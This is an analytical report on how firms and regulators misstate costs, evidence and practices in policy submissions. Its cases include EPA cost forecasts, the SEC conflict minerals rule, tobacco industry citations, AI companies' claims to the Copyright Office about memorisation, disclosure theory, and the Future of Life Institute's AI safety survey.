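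The count of 14 to three is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a forecaster can be right on average and still overestimate most of the time. Suppose an agency forecasts that four rules will cost $100 million each. Three turn out to cost $70 million each and the fourth costs $190 million. The total matches the forecast, yet three of the four forecasts were too high. Harrington and colleagues couldn't measure the errors precisely enough to rule out this pattern, but they found that overestimates were more common among the larger rules, which is evidence against it.

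They also separated total cost from unit cost, the cost of removing each unit of pollution. If an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each and only 50 need to do anything, the total is half the forecast even though the estimate per factory was correct. For rules made by the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, unit cost estimates were often about right, and about as many were too high as too low. Most of the overestimation of total costs came from misjudging how much pollution a rule would remove. When a rule removes less than expected, the public pays less but also gets less pollution reduction. For example, industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many plants had not fully complied.

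Predicted unit costs were consistently too high for rules that use prices or tradable permits and let firms choose how to cut pollution. Before Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide in 1990, some in industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton. In early 1999 a permit cost about $150. Scrubbers removed around 95% of the gas, against a forecast of 80–85%. Power stations could mix in much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought, and deregulated railways made that coal easier to obtain. Comparisons of this kind often confuse average and marginal costs, so the tenfold gap is only a rough measure.

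Innovation like this is the usual innocent explanation for a forecast that proves too high. Before US officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy only three. An honest forecaster who prices the equipment on sale today will miss such improvements. Delay can add to the effect. If industry's protests delay a rule by two years and engineers find a cheaper method in that time, the original figure may have been about right for the rule as first planned.

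Agencies also change rules after forecasting their cost. The EPA expected a 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then gave them emergency permission to use another weedkiller, paraquat, and they saved around $400,000 a year. The forecast was far from the outcome, but it was for a ban without that permission.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) found that such surprises are normal. It reviewed published research on 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms had complied in ways substantially different from what the agency expected. Only a few of the studies provided much information about a rule's total cost.

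Regulators have their own reasons to estimate costs on the high side. Many US environmental laws require the EPA to show that a standard is achievable with available technology, so the agency estimates the cost of an existing method that will stand up in court, even though firms are free to find a cheaper one. Estimates that are too low are also more likely to be corrected, because worried companies quickly point them out, while nobody has much reason to complain about estimates that are too high.

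The agencies' overestimates aren't wholly independent of industry, though. Harrington and colleagues note that most of the data comes directly or indirectly from the regulated firms, and that the EPA's contractors often hire former industry employees to make the estimates. If firms inflate their figures, an agency can overestimate costs in good faith.

All these comparisons cover only direct spending. They leave out managers' time, abandoned investments and effects on the rest of the economy. In some economic models, the long-run cost of environmental regulation is 30–50% higher than direct spending. A company could therefore reasonably forecast a higher cost than researchers later measured, provided it said that its forecast included these wider losses.

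### Conflict minerals: forecasts from $71 million to $16 billion

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make public companies investigate and report whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products came from mines controlled by armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. Forecasts of the first-year cost differed by a factor of more than 200. The last column of the table compares each forecast with a later survey's estimate of the actual cost, $710 million.

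| Forecast | First-year cost | Multiple of the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, first estimate | $71 million | 0.1 |
| Lowest estimate sent to the SEC | $387 million | 0.5 |
| SEC, final rule (2012) | $3–4 billion | 4 to 6 |
| Tulane University (2011) | $7.9 billion | 11 |
| National Association of Manufacturers (2011), lower figure | $9.4 billion | 13 |
| National Association of Manufacturers (2011), higher figure | $16 billion | 23 |

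Schwartz and Nelson (2016) criticized these forecasts in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an industry lobby group, based its $16 billion estimate on the cost of a European ban on toxic materials in electronics. The European law restricted what companies could sell, whereas the American one only required them to report, and the SEC rejected the comparison.

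NAM's lower figure came from a model with several parts. One was the cost of rewriting contracts:

5,994 companies × 2,000 suppliers × 2 hours × $50 an hour = about $1.2 billion.

NAM took the figure of 2,000 suppliers from a survey of its members, but didn't disclose how many replied or what it asked them. It also assumed that each company would spend $1 million on computer systems, which for 5,994 companies comes to about $6 billion.

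NAM used the SEC staff's own estimate of 5,994 companies, made when they proposed the rule, but only about 1,300 companies filed reports. This difference alone made NAM's total 4.6 times too high. The rest of the excess, a factor of about three, came from the cost per company. NAM's model implies about $1.6 million per company, and the later survey about $550,000. The SEC's final estimate works out at $500,000 to $670,000, so the SEC was close on the cost per company and wrong mainly about the number of companies, much as Harrington and colleagues found for other agencies. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts included some costs to suppliers and the survey asked only the companies that filed.

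The SEC also softened the rule. The final version let most companies skip an outside audit for at least two years, and guidance in 2014 relaxed the audit requirement further, according to the National Law Review. NAM and Tulane had both predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in audit costs. *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*, published by The Race to the Bottom, reports survey results showing that all companies together spent $650,000 on audits. After lobbying by industry associations, the SEC also excluded chemical compounds from the rule, which reduced the number of companies it covered. This change explains part of the gap between the predicted and actual numbers of companies.

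The survey's two items for computer systems came to about $138 million, or roughly $106,000 per company, compared with the $1 million NAM had predicted. The softening of the rule doesn't explain this gap. Industry had found a cheap method, in which companies sent their suppliers a standard questionnaire written by an industry-backed body, then checked the smelters that suppliers named against a public list. Most of the companies whose reports Schwartz studied did nothing more.

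Some of the saving may therefore have come from lower-quality reports. In testimony to Congress before the final rule, NAM (2012) said that most manufacturers would find it impossible to file "meaningful and informative information" straight away, and asked for a phase-in period. Many of the eventual reports were perfunctory, which suggests that NAM's concern about quality was reasonable, although its cost prediction was far off.

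The actual cost is uncertain. Tulane, which ran the survey, got replies from only 112 of the 1,300 companies, and firms have some incentive to exaggerate what a rule has cost them. Elm Sustainability Partners, a consultancy, put the cost at $600–800 million, according to the Enough Project, a campaign group that supports the rule. The highest figure, $4.7 billion, comes from the American Action Forum, a think tank. The Metals Service Center Institute (2016), a trade body opposed to the rule, publicised it. The $4.7 billion exceeds the SEC's forecast for the first year, which is hard to reconcile with only a fifth as many companies filing as the SEC expected, unless it covers several years. Schwartz and Nelson conclude that the rule probably cost much less than forecast, but that nobody has a reliable figure.

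Tulane University's forecast shows that an outsider can overestimate costs too. Tulane criticised NAM for inflating the number of suppliers, but itself forecast a cost of $7.9 billion. It based many of its assumptions on a survey by IPC, an electronics trade association, to which 60 of 3,839 firms had replied. Its figure for small companies' computer systems was the average of seven answers, and for large companies' systems it used NAM's figure of $1 million.

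The SEC then adjusted both models to produce its final estimate. It considered NAM's figure of 2,000 suppliers too high and used 1,060, roughly halfway between that and a lower figure from the IPC survey. It cut the estimated computer costs of large companies to $410,000, exactly twice what Tulane had assumed for small ones. It gave no evidence for either change. Journalists, academics and judges later cited the result as an official figure. An agency that starts from an industry estimate and lowers it can still end up with a figure that is far too high, and the public may not realise where the figure came from.

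### What firms say they would lose if Europe refused them a chemical

To keep using a substance on the EU's Authorisation List, a company often has to show that no suitable alternative exists and that the benefits to society of continued use outweigh the risks. Its estimate of those benefits is a forecast of the cost of regulation, because the benefits are what the company, its customers and everyone else would lose if the Commission refused authorisation.

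Ambec and Coria cite a 2017 comparison by the European Chemicals Agency in which the applicants' combined figures implied benefits 100 times as large as the risks. The agency's technical experts assessed the same uses and estimated a ratio of 15 to one. Firms could produce this nearly sevenfold gap without wildly exaggerating any single number, for example by doubling the benefits and leaving out 70% of the risks.

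The applicants may not have been trying to mislead anyone. Ambec and Coria caution that the gap could reflect strategy or a lack of skill in assessing risks and benefits, and few manufacturers have much experience estimating the monetary cost of cancer cases. A lack of skill alone wouldn't obviously push the combined total so far in the applicants' favour, but firms know their own profits far better than they know the harm to workers and neighbours, so an inexperienced firm could easily count all of its profits and miss some of the harm.

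The experts' ratio is a second estimate, not a measured outcome. The experts start from the information in the applications, so their estimates may reflect some of the applicants' optimism. The ratio has also changed. ECHA's later review, *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), put the benefits of continued use of carcinogens and substances that harm reproduction at €8.7 billion a year and the health risks at €0.5 billion, a ratio of almost 20 to one.

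The exaggeration made no difference to the basic recommendation. According to a summary of the 2017 report republished by Certifico, the agency's committees recommended granting every application, since a ratio of 15 to one passes the test just as 100 to one does. Exaggeration could help applicants more with the terms of the permit. They propose how long it should run before a review, and a use with enormous benefits and tiny risks seems to justify a long period. By the 2021 review, the committees were recommending periods on average 2.7 years shorter than applicants wanted, and in about half of their opinions they asked for extra measures to control or monitor the risks.

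## Scientific and technical claims in submissions

Officials can check a claim about what a published study found by reading the study, whereas it can take years to find out whether a cost forecast was right. But a long submission can cite dozens of sources, and reading them takes time. According to *An evaluation of the evidence submitted to Australian alcohol advertising policy consultations*, governments generally place few requirements on the truthfulness of submissions.

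In 2012 the UK Department of Health consulted on standardised packaging for cigarettes, meaning packs of one shape and colour with large picture warnings and no branding except the name. It had already commissioned a systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the research on a question by a fixed method. The review covered 37 studies and found strong evidence that standardised packs would be less attractive and make health warnings more effective. The four main tobacco companies responded to the consultation with 1,521 pages citing 143 pieces of research.

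### Comparing the companies' citations with the originals

Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, looked up the sources cited by two of the companies, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Japan Tobacco International (JTI). They analysed the arguments that plain packs would not work: 15 pages of BAT's main submission, 26 of JTI's, and 64 from three expert reports the companies submitted. This took one experienced researcher 26 working days.

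The team counted 28 misleading uses of a source in BAT's 15 pages, or nearly two a page, and 13 in JTI's 26 pages. The table shows four of them.

| What the company wrote | What the source contained |
|---|---|
| BAT: in a survey of reasons for quitting smoking, none of the main reasons involved packaging | Packaging was not among the answers people could choose |
| BAT: researchers concluded that daily smokers looked at warnings more when the pack was branded | The researchers concluded that plain packs made no difference to daily smokers, and that non-smokers and light smokers looked at the warnings more |
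| JTI: the systematic review found that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed" | The same sentence continued that the findings tended to support a deterrent effect |
| BAT: US officials estimated that the effect of graphic warnings on smoking rates was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero" | The same sentence gave the officials' conclusion that the warnings would reduce smoking, and explained that they had very little data |

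Only the second of these is plainly false. BAT's remark about the survey is literally true, and the last two quotations are accurate but incomplete. BAT had a fair point about the American estimate, since the officials accepted that the benefit might be zero, but it reported their uncertainty and left out their conclusion.

BAT also cited a report by the US Surgeon General to show that the real causes of smoking were things like parents, friends and price. One chapter discusses such influences, but the next, which BAT didn't mention, concludes that tobacco advertising and promotion cause young people to start smoking. It also finds suggestive but insufficient evidence that changes to packs had made cigarettes more appealing to them.

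Some of the team's examples are disagreements about method. JTI complained that the systematic review had included three studies that existed only as abstracts. Ulucanlar and colleagues reply that including unpublished work is good practice and that the reviewers had fuller versions of at least two of the three. JTI's complaint seems weak, but it isn't a misquotation, so the totals of 28 and 13 depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

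### Standards of proof that no study could meet

When the consultation opened, no country had introduced plain packs, so researchers had studied the steps by which the packs might reduce smoking, for example by showing people different designs and asking which they found attractive. BAT and JTI objected that these studies did not measure real smoking behaviour.

The policy was meant to reduce smoking, so it was reasonable to want evidence about behaviour. But nobody could collect that evidence until some country adopted plain packs, and the companies argued that no country should adopt them without it. Australia was about to go first, and the submissions already contained a warning that its results might not apply elsewhere. According to the companies' side, the ideal study would randomly assign whole cities to plain or branded packs for a long period. But smokers in such a study would see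 both kinds whenever they travelled.

JTI's experts examined 23 of the 37 studies in the systematic review. All 23 had results favourable to plain packs, and the experts judged every one unreliable. The review had rated 21 of them as medium quality and two as high. Two academic groups later assessed the review for an independent inquiry led by Sir Cyril Chantler. *Just how plain are plain tobacco packs* reports that both groups considered it to be of a high standard.

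Ulucanlar and colleagues also examined two of the experts' critiques in detail, both by the business professor Timothy Devinney. In one, he criticised a survey of young women for comparing packs in pairs, but the women had rated them one at a time. In the other, he missed a real weakness in an experiment where smokers bid for packs. The groups differed in size, which made an effect harder to detect. Ulucanlar's team took comments from the researchers behind both studies, so its verdict on these critiques isn't wholly independent. The misquotations are stronger evidence because anyone can look them up.

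The companies were much less strict about research that suited them. BAT suggested that plain packs might tempt teenagers as a "forbidden fruit", based on a single study and despite the study's own warning that its findings were difficult to generalise.

The government postponed its decision, largely because of doubts about the evidence, but Ulucanlar and colleagues couldn't establish how much the companies' submissions had contributed to those doubts.

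### What the companies cited and what they left out

The four companies cited 77 pieces of evidence of their own to support their claim that plain packs would not work. Only 17 were about plain packs. The tobacco industry had funded or had links to 14 of these, and none of the 17 had been peer reviewed, meaning assessed by other specialists before publication in a journal.

Much of the other material was about why people smoke. Parents, friends and price may well matter more than packaging, but plain packs could still reduce smoking. An official might read accurate summaries of dozens of sound studies and wrongly think they counted against the policy.

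The companies had better evidence to offer. Documents released through lawsuits show that tobacco firms, including BAT, had studied packaging for years. The firms found that a pack could change how smokers thought a cigarette tasted, and could make it seem milder and so less harmful. The Department of Health had asked respondents for any further evidence about packaging they thought would be helpful. None of the four companies mentioned this internal research in its published submission, although they may have shared some of it in confidence.

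The companies also argued that plain packs would hurt small shops and encourage smuggling. For *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) obtained 74 of the 83 items cited for these claims and checked their authors for financial links to the industry. The researchers couldn't classify one item.

| | Independent of the industry | Linked to the industry |
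|---|---|---|
| Items | 38 | 35 |
| About packaging | 9 | 32 |
| Opinion only | 9 | 23 |
| Peer reviewed | 2 | 0 |

Most of the independent sources were about smuggling or the economy in general, and many came from government or parliament. The companies relied mainly on sources linked to themselves to connect these problems with plain packs, and they didn't disclose the link in 32 of the 35 cases. The government sources made the argument look well supported, but they didn't support the disputed connection to plain packs.

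Evans-Reeves and colleagues define a link broadly. They count a letter signed by 51 members of parliament as linked because seven of them had accepted hospitality from JTI. A link also doesn't make a source wrong. Seven industry-commissioned reports did state who had paid for them, although an official would have had to open each report to find out.

Peer review is also an imperfect guide to independence. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* compared 21 industry submissions on e-cigarettes in New Zealand with 36 from health organisations. It found that 37% of the industry's sources were peer reviewed, against 64% of the health organisations'. But 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources that industry cited were peer reviewed.

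### Alcohol and e-cigarettes

Alcohol companies made similar arguments when the Scottish government consulted on minimum prices and other measures in 2008. In *Industry Use of Evidence to Influence Alcohol Policy*, McCambridge, Hawkins and Holden (2013) examined 27 submissions from producers, retailers and their associations. Many accused the government of relying on weak or selective evidence, yet 14 contained no references. The Portman Group, an industry body, said research had "widely discredited" the idea of reducing drinking across the whole population, and cited one of the main texts setting out that idea.

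Several submissions praised a local project in the English town of St Neots, where shops and police had worked together against under-age drinking. The Wine and Spirit Trade Association reported a 94% fall in the number of young people caught with alcohol. Police caught 32 in their first nine operations, one in the tenth and two in the eleventh. The 94% matches a fall from 32 to two, which compares nine operations with one. The average per operation fell from about 3.6 to 1.5, a 58% drop, and two operations are too few to tell much. The association also reported a 42% drop in antisocial behaviour, but it compared August with February, when fewer people spend their evenings outdoors.

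The largest of these studies is *Industry actor communication practices in submissions on electronic nicotine delivery system policy* (2025), published in *Tobacco Control*. It examined a random sample of 196 submissions on e-cigarette policy in Australia, made by companies and others with a financial interest to 13 consultations held between 2017 and 2023. It found that 96% of the submissions misused evidence.

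That figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers' definition of misuse included stating facts without a source, which 92% of the submissions did. Retailers and distributors wrote 43% of the sample, and a shopkeeper who writes a few pages without footnotes isn't necessarily misleading anyone. The share of submissions that cited evidence misleadingly, 48%, is a better measure of deception. It may be an underestimate, since the researchers assumed a citation was accurate if they couldn't find the source. They didn't examine submissions from health groups, so it isn't clear how much worse the industry was than its opponents.

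### AI companies on whether models store copies

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office invited comments on AI through a notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). Developers train language models on huge collections of text, including copyrighted books. One disputed question was whether a trained model still contains any of those works. If it does, the model might count as an unauthorised copy.

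OpenAI told the Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" inside a model, in any format. Reisner's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), in *The Atlantic*, quotes both statements and reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and others made similar claims. PetaPixel's *Here's Why AI Companies Think They Can Use Photographers' Work Without Compensation* (2023) quotes Stability AI, which makes image generators: "Models learn behaviors, they do not store works."

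Someone had to test the models to check these claims, because an official couldn't do it by looking up a citation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from four commercial models. They supplied a short passage from each book and measured how much of the rest the model reproduced. To rule out coincidence, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. They also tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and recovered nothing.

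The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Developer | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model, chosen to recover as much text as possible. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a minimum. The researchers recovered more text from it when they started again from later chapters of the books they tested.

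The figures also don't show how much of a typical book a model retains, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10% or less, and for one of the 13 books they recovered nothing from any model. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

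### How far the companies' statements can be defended

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which the developer adjusts during training. A model can't reproduce 9,070 words of a novel almost exactly unless its numbers somehow encode them. But it contains no file of the novel's text, so an engineer might say in good faith that it stores no copy. A German court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics compared the model to an MP3 or a JPEG, which also holds a work in a compressed and slightly altered form. The court found that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy, but its ruling was under appeal in January 2026. By then two US courts had held that training on copyrighted works can be fair use, which doesn't need the owner's permission. Both judges noted that the authors suing had no compelling evidence of models reproducing their books.

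The companies can also say that memorisation seemed rare in 2023. OpenAI told the Copyright Office this, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, so its full submission was more candid than the sentence people quote from it. Specialists have also revised their views since then. In Ars Technica's *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London describes "growing evidence that memorization is a bigger thing than previously believed". Ahmed and colleagues measured what researchers can recover when they try, so their results don't show that ordinary users often receive copied text.

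But neither of the quoted sentences allows for exceptions, even rare ones. Researchers had been extracting memorised text from language models since at least 2021, and OpenAI evidently knew about the problem, because it described such cases as rare.

The third defence is that the four models in the study date from 2025. Google's 2023 models may have retained much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in 2023 other researchers extracted a verbatim passage of more than 4,000 characters from OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5. Both companies were also describing how models work in general, to an office considering rules that would apply to later models too.

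The most striking result, 95.8%, comes from Anthropic's model, so it can't be used to judge the accuracy of OpenAI's or Google's statements. The figure is 76.8% for Google and 4.0% for OpenAI, which is still about 3,200 words of a copyrighted novel. Stability AI's statement was about image models, which Ahmed and colleagues didn't test, though Reisner found that some of these can reproduce art and photographs from their training data.

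Google's statement is literally true only if a "copy" has to be a separate, readable file. Read that way, it doesn't address what matters for copyright, which is whether anyone can get the work back out of the model. On any reading that addresses this, Google's blanket denial is false for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's is false for GPT-4.1. This doesn't show that either company lied in 2023, because the public doesn't know what tests they had run on their own models by then. A candid answer would have needed only one more sentence, saying that models sometimes retain passages of their training data and that nobody yet knew how much.

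The Copyright Office did not adopt the blanket denial. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, it concluded that a model's numbers may themselves infringe copyright if the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression from a particular work. It also took a case-by-case view of fair use, expecting some training to qualify and some not. The Office released this report as a pre-publication version in May 2025, eight months before Ahmed and colleagues released their results. Under the Office's approach, someone still has to find out what each model has memorised, and the developers are in the best position to do so.

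## Omission and refusal to answer

A firm can hide an awkward fact without misstating it, by leaving it out, skipping the question or ignoring the request. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this should seldom work. They were writing about sellers who know more than their customers, but the reasoning also covers firms and regulators. It assumes that the listener can check a fact once she sees it and that she treats silence as a bad sign.

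### Why silence should give a firm away

Suppose five battery makers have fire rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per million cells. A regulator knows the five rates but not which firm has which. Each firm can show her its records, which it can't fake, or say nothing. Each wants her to think its rate is low.

If all five say nothing, her best guess for each is the average, 30. Economists call what happens next "unravelling":

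1. The firms with rates of 10 and 20 show their records, since both look better than 30.
2. The silent firms now average 40, so the firm with a rate of 30 shows its records too.
3. The last two average 45, so the firm with a rate of 40 speaks up.
4. Only the firm with a rate of 50 is left, and the regulator can work out its rate whether it speaks or not.

She learns every rate without compelling anyone to answer. If real firms behaved like this, a voluntary survey would be about as informative as a subpoena.

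The argument works only if the regulator notices the omission, and in an open consultation she may not know that a firm has withheld a study.

### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling can stop early if the regulator can't tell whether a firm has the information, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of all battery makers have never counted their fires. Firms that have counted 10, 20 or 30 still show their records, but firms that have counted 40 or 50 can now hide among those with nothing to show. Out of every 100 firms, 50 have no figure and an average rate of 30, while 20 are hiding an average of 45. The regulator's best guess for a silent firm is therefore

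(50 × 30 + 20 × 45) / 70 ≈ 34,

which suits a firm with a rate of 50 very well. She can narrow the gap by first asking each firm whether it has counted. A firm that has counted would then have to lie to stay hidden.

Disclosure can also help a firm's competitors. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that some firms will then stay silent even if everyone knows they have the information. Suppose that opening its records costs a firm as much as 12 extra fires would. The firm with a rate of 10 still discloses, since 10 + 12 is less than the regulator's guess of 30. Her guess for the rest rises to 35, so the firm with a rate of 20 discloses too, since 20 + 12 is less than 35. Her guess then rises to 40, but the firm with a rate of 30 stays silent because 30 + 12 is more than 40, and the unravelling stops. Her guess of 40 is right on average for the three silent firms, but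 she can't tell the firm with a rate of 30 from the one with 50, and she would be wrong to assume the worst about each.

Third, the argument can fail because the listener isn't suspicious enough. If the regulator assumes every silent firm has the average rate of 30, the firms with rates of 40 and 50 gain by saying nothing.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they weren't withholding it by mistake. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was more favourable than it was, at least when they had no repeated feedback.

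Officials may be warier than the people in an experiment, but they rarely get that sort of feedback, because firms seldom reveal later what they withheld. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

### A survey of AI companies

A survey by a civil society group is a good test of whether unravelling happens, because every firm gets the same questions, anyone can see the blanks, and no firm has to answer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, has run such a survey since before the summer of 2025. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the firms FLI grades, was an early supporter of FLI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

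The survey feeds into a report card that FLI publishes twice a year. For the fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of their evidence was public. The survey covers practices that companies seldom publish, and has four parts:

- Whistleblowing (16 questions): which concerns staff can report, to whom, and how the company protects them.
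- External testing (6 questions): which outsiders tested the newest model before release, how independent they were, how much access they had and whether they could publish.
- Internal deployment (3 questions): what the company checks before its own staff start using a model widely.
- Safety practices (9 questions): safety teams, emergency plans, warnings to the authorities and similar matters.

Most questions are multiple choice, with room for comments. FLI asks companies not to include anything confidential, promises to publish all the answers, and lets companies skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer.

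The table shows which companies answered in the last three editions and each company's overall score out of 4.3. For summer 2025, the record of who answered comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), and the scores come from the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The next column comes from the winter edition of the same index (2025).

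| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Silent, 2.64 | Answered, 2.67 | Answered, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Answered, 2.10 | Answered, 2.31 | Answered, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Silent, 1.76 | Answered, 2.08 | Answered, 2.01 |
| Meta | Silent, 1.06 | Silent, 1.10 | Answered, 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | Answered, 0.62 | Answered, 1.12 | Answered, 0.88 |
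| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Silent, 0.98 | Silent, 0.87 |
| xAI | Answered, 1.23 | Answered, 1.17 | Silent, 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Silent, 0.37 | Silent, 1.02 | Silent, 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Silent, 0.33 |
| Answered | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, with Meta replacing xAI in the latest. In FLI's press release for the winter edition, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". This is true if it means the total had never reached five, but OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered that summer.

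Unravelling predicts that at most the worst firm stays silent, but four of the nine firms did. Whether a firm answers also depends on who asks. Meta ignored FLI's survey in the autumn of 2025 but sent a report to a transparency index at Stanford University, while Anthropic answered the survey but sent Stanford no report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI sent Stanford nothing either.

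### Full answers, vague answers and blanks

Some of the published answers are candid enough to be embarrassing. In response to FLI's questions, OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its newest model after its own staff had begun using it widely. It also said it has no written policy of telling the authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

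OpenAI listed only METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the American and British government institutes as outside testers with no financial ties to it. The list omits five other groups that had tested its model. OpenAI added that METR had not evaluated this particular model, for lack of capacity. Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its testers, though the payment does not depend on their conclusions, and that it has the final say over what it publishes about their findings.

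A company can answer one question frankly and evade the next. FLI asked what safety testing each company requires before wide internal use of a model. OpenAI replied with two paragraphs about why internal use is becoming riskier, how the company is "accelerating work" on the problem, and how it monitors the AI agents that write its code. It did not say what tests a model has to pass. When FLI asked which safeguards the company requires for internal use, OpenAI pointed to the same reply.

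FLI also asked for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". On emergency plans, FLI listed five measures and asked companies to tick those they had in place. Anthropic ticked "Other" and linked to three of its public documents, leaving readers to search them for the answer. Another company ticked all five but gave readers no way to check.

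A company's comments can contradict the option it ticked, so anyone who counts only the ticked boxes may record a wrong answer. FLI asked Google DeepMind whether it had released exactly the model that went through the final safety tests. The company ticked the option that it had changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. In the comment box, it candidly wrote that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. It explained that it gives more detail in its full reports on new flagship models, and that it didn't count 3.1 Pro as one.

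Omissions are harder to see than refusals, because a company that skips half the questions still counts as having answered. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, stating that nothing had changed since the previous year. Of the three companies that filled in that section, only one said how quickly it commits to responding to a report. Only Google DeepMind and OpenAI described how independent their testers were, although Anthropic and Meta had also used outside testers.

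### Did silence lower a company's score?

In summer 2026 the five companies that answered averaged 1.83 and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Much of this gap reflects which companies now choose to answer rather than a penalty for silence. A year earlier, the silent companies averaged slightly more than those that answered, 1.46 against 1.32. Anthropic ranked first that summer without answering, while Zhipu answered and got an F. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already scored well when they were silent, and both had joined the group that answered by 2026, which raised its average.

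Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes some of this problem, and the comparison shows no sign that answering helped. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering between summer and winter 2025, and Anthropic's score rose by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.32. The other five companies did not change whether they answered, and their scores rose by an average of 0.27. The biggest gain was 0.65, for DeepSeek, which did not answer either time.

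Scores in the next two editions are more consistent with a penalty for not answering. Meta started answering and its score rose by 0.22, while every other company's fell. xAI stopped answering and its score fell by 0.52. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, which reviewers praised, and DeepSeek, which answered neither time, fell by 0.55. FLI had also changed some of its indicators and reviewers between editions. With so few companies, an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily go undetected.

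The scoring method also suggests that any direct penalty for not answering is small. Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, and reviewers decide how much each indicator matters. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, answering would add at most 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Z.ai answered in 2026 and scored 0.88, while Alibaba didn't and scored 0.87. Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI all got a D for Information Sharing.

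A company may draw more criticism for answering a question candidly than for leaving it blank. After OpenAI disclosed that external tests had come after wide internal use, FLI publicly advised it to assess the risks before such use. FLI also urged it to commit to warning the authorities. FLI's recommendations to other companies mention neither point, even for companies that left the questions blank. The disclosure did OpenAI little harm, since reviewers still ranked it first for risk assessment. But a company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that skipping an awkward question is safer than answering it.

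### Would the missing answers have looked bad?

When Anthropic and Google DeepMind first filled in the survey, FLI credited both with better governance for sharing details of their whistleblowing policies. By not responding earlier, they had left out information that counted in their favour, so a reader who assumed the worst in summer 2025 would have been wrong about them, at least on whistleblowing.

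Unanswered questions in a returned survey can mislead in the same way. Only three of the five companies answered the question about warning the authorities, and the two that skipped it included Anthropic, Meta or both. Yet FLI found passages about reporting risks or incidents to the authorities in the published documents of both Anthropic and Meta.

Many answers from the four companies that were silent in 2026 would probably have looked bad. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies, have published a whistleblowing policy. FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. These judgements are based on public documents, though, and a company may do things it doesn't publish.

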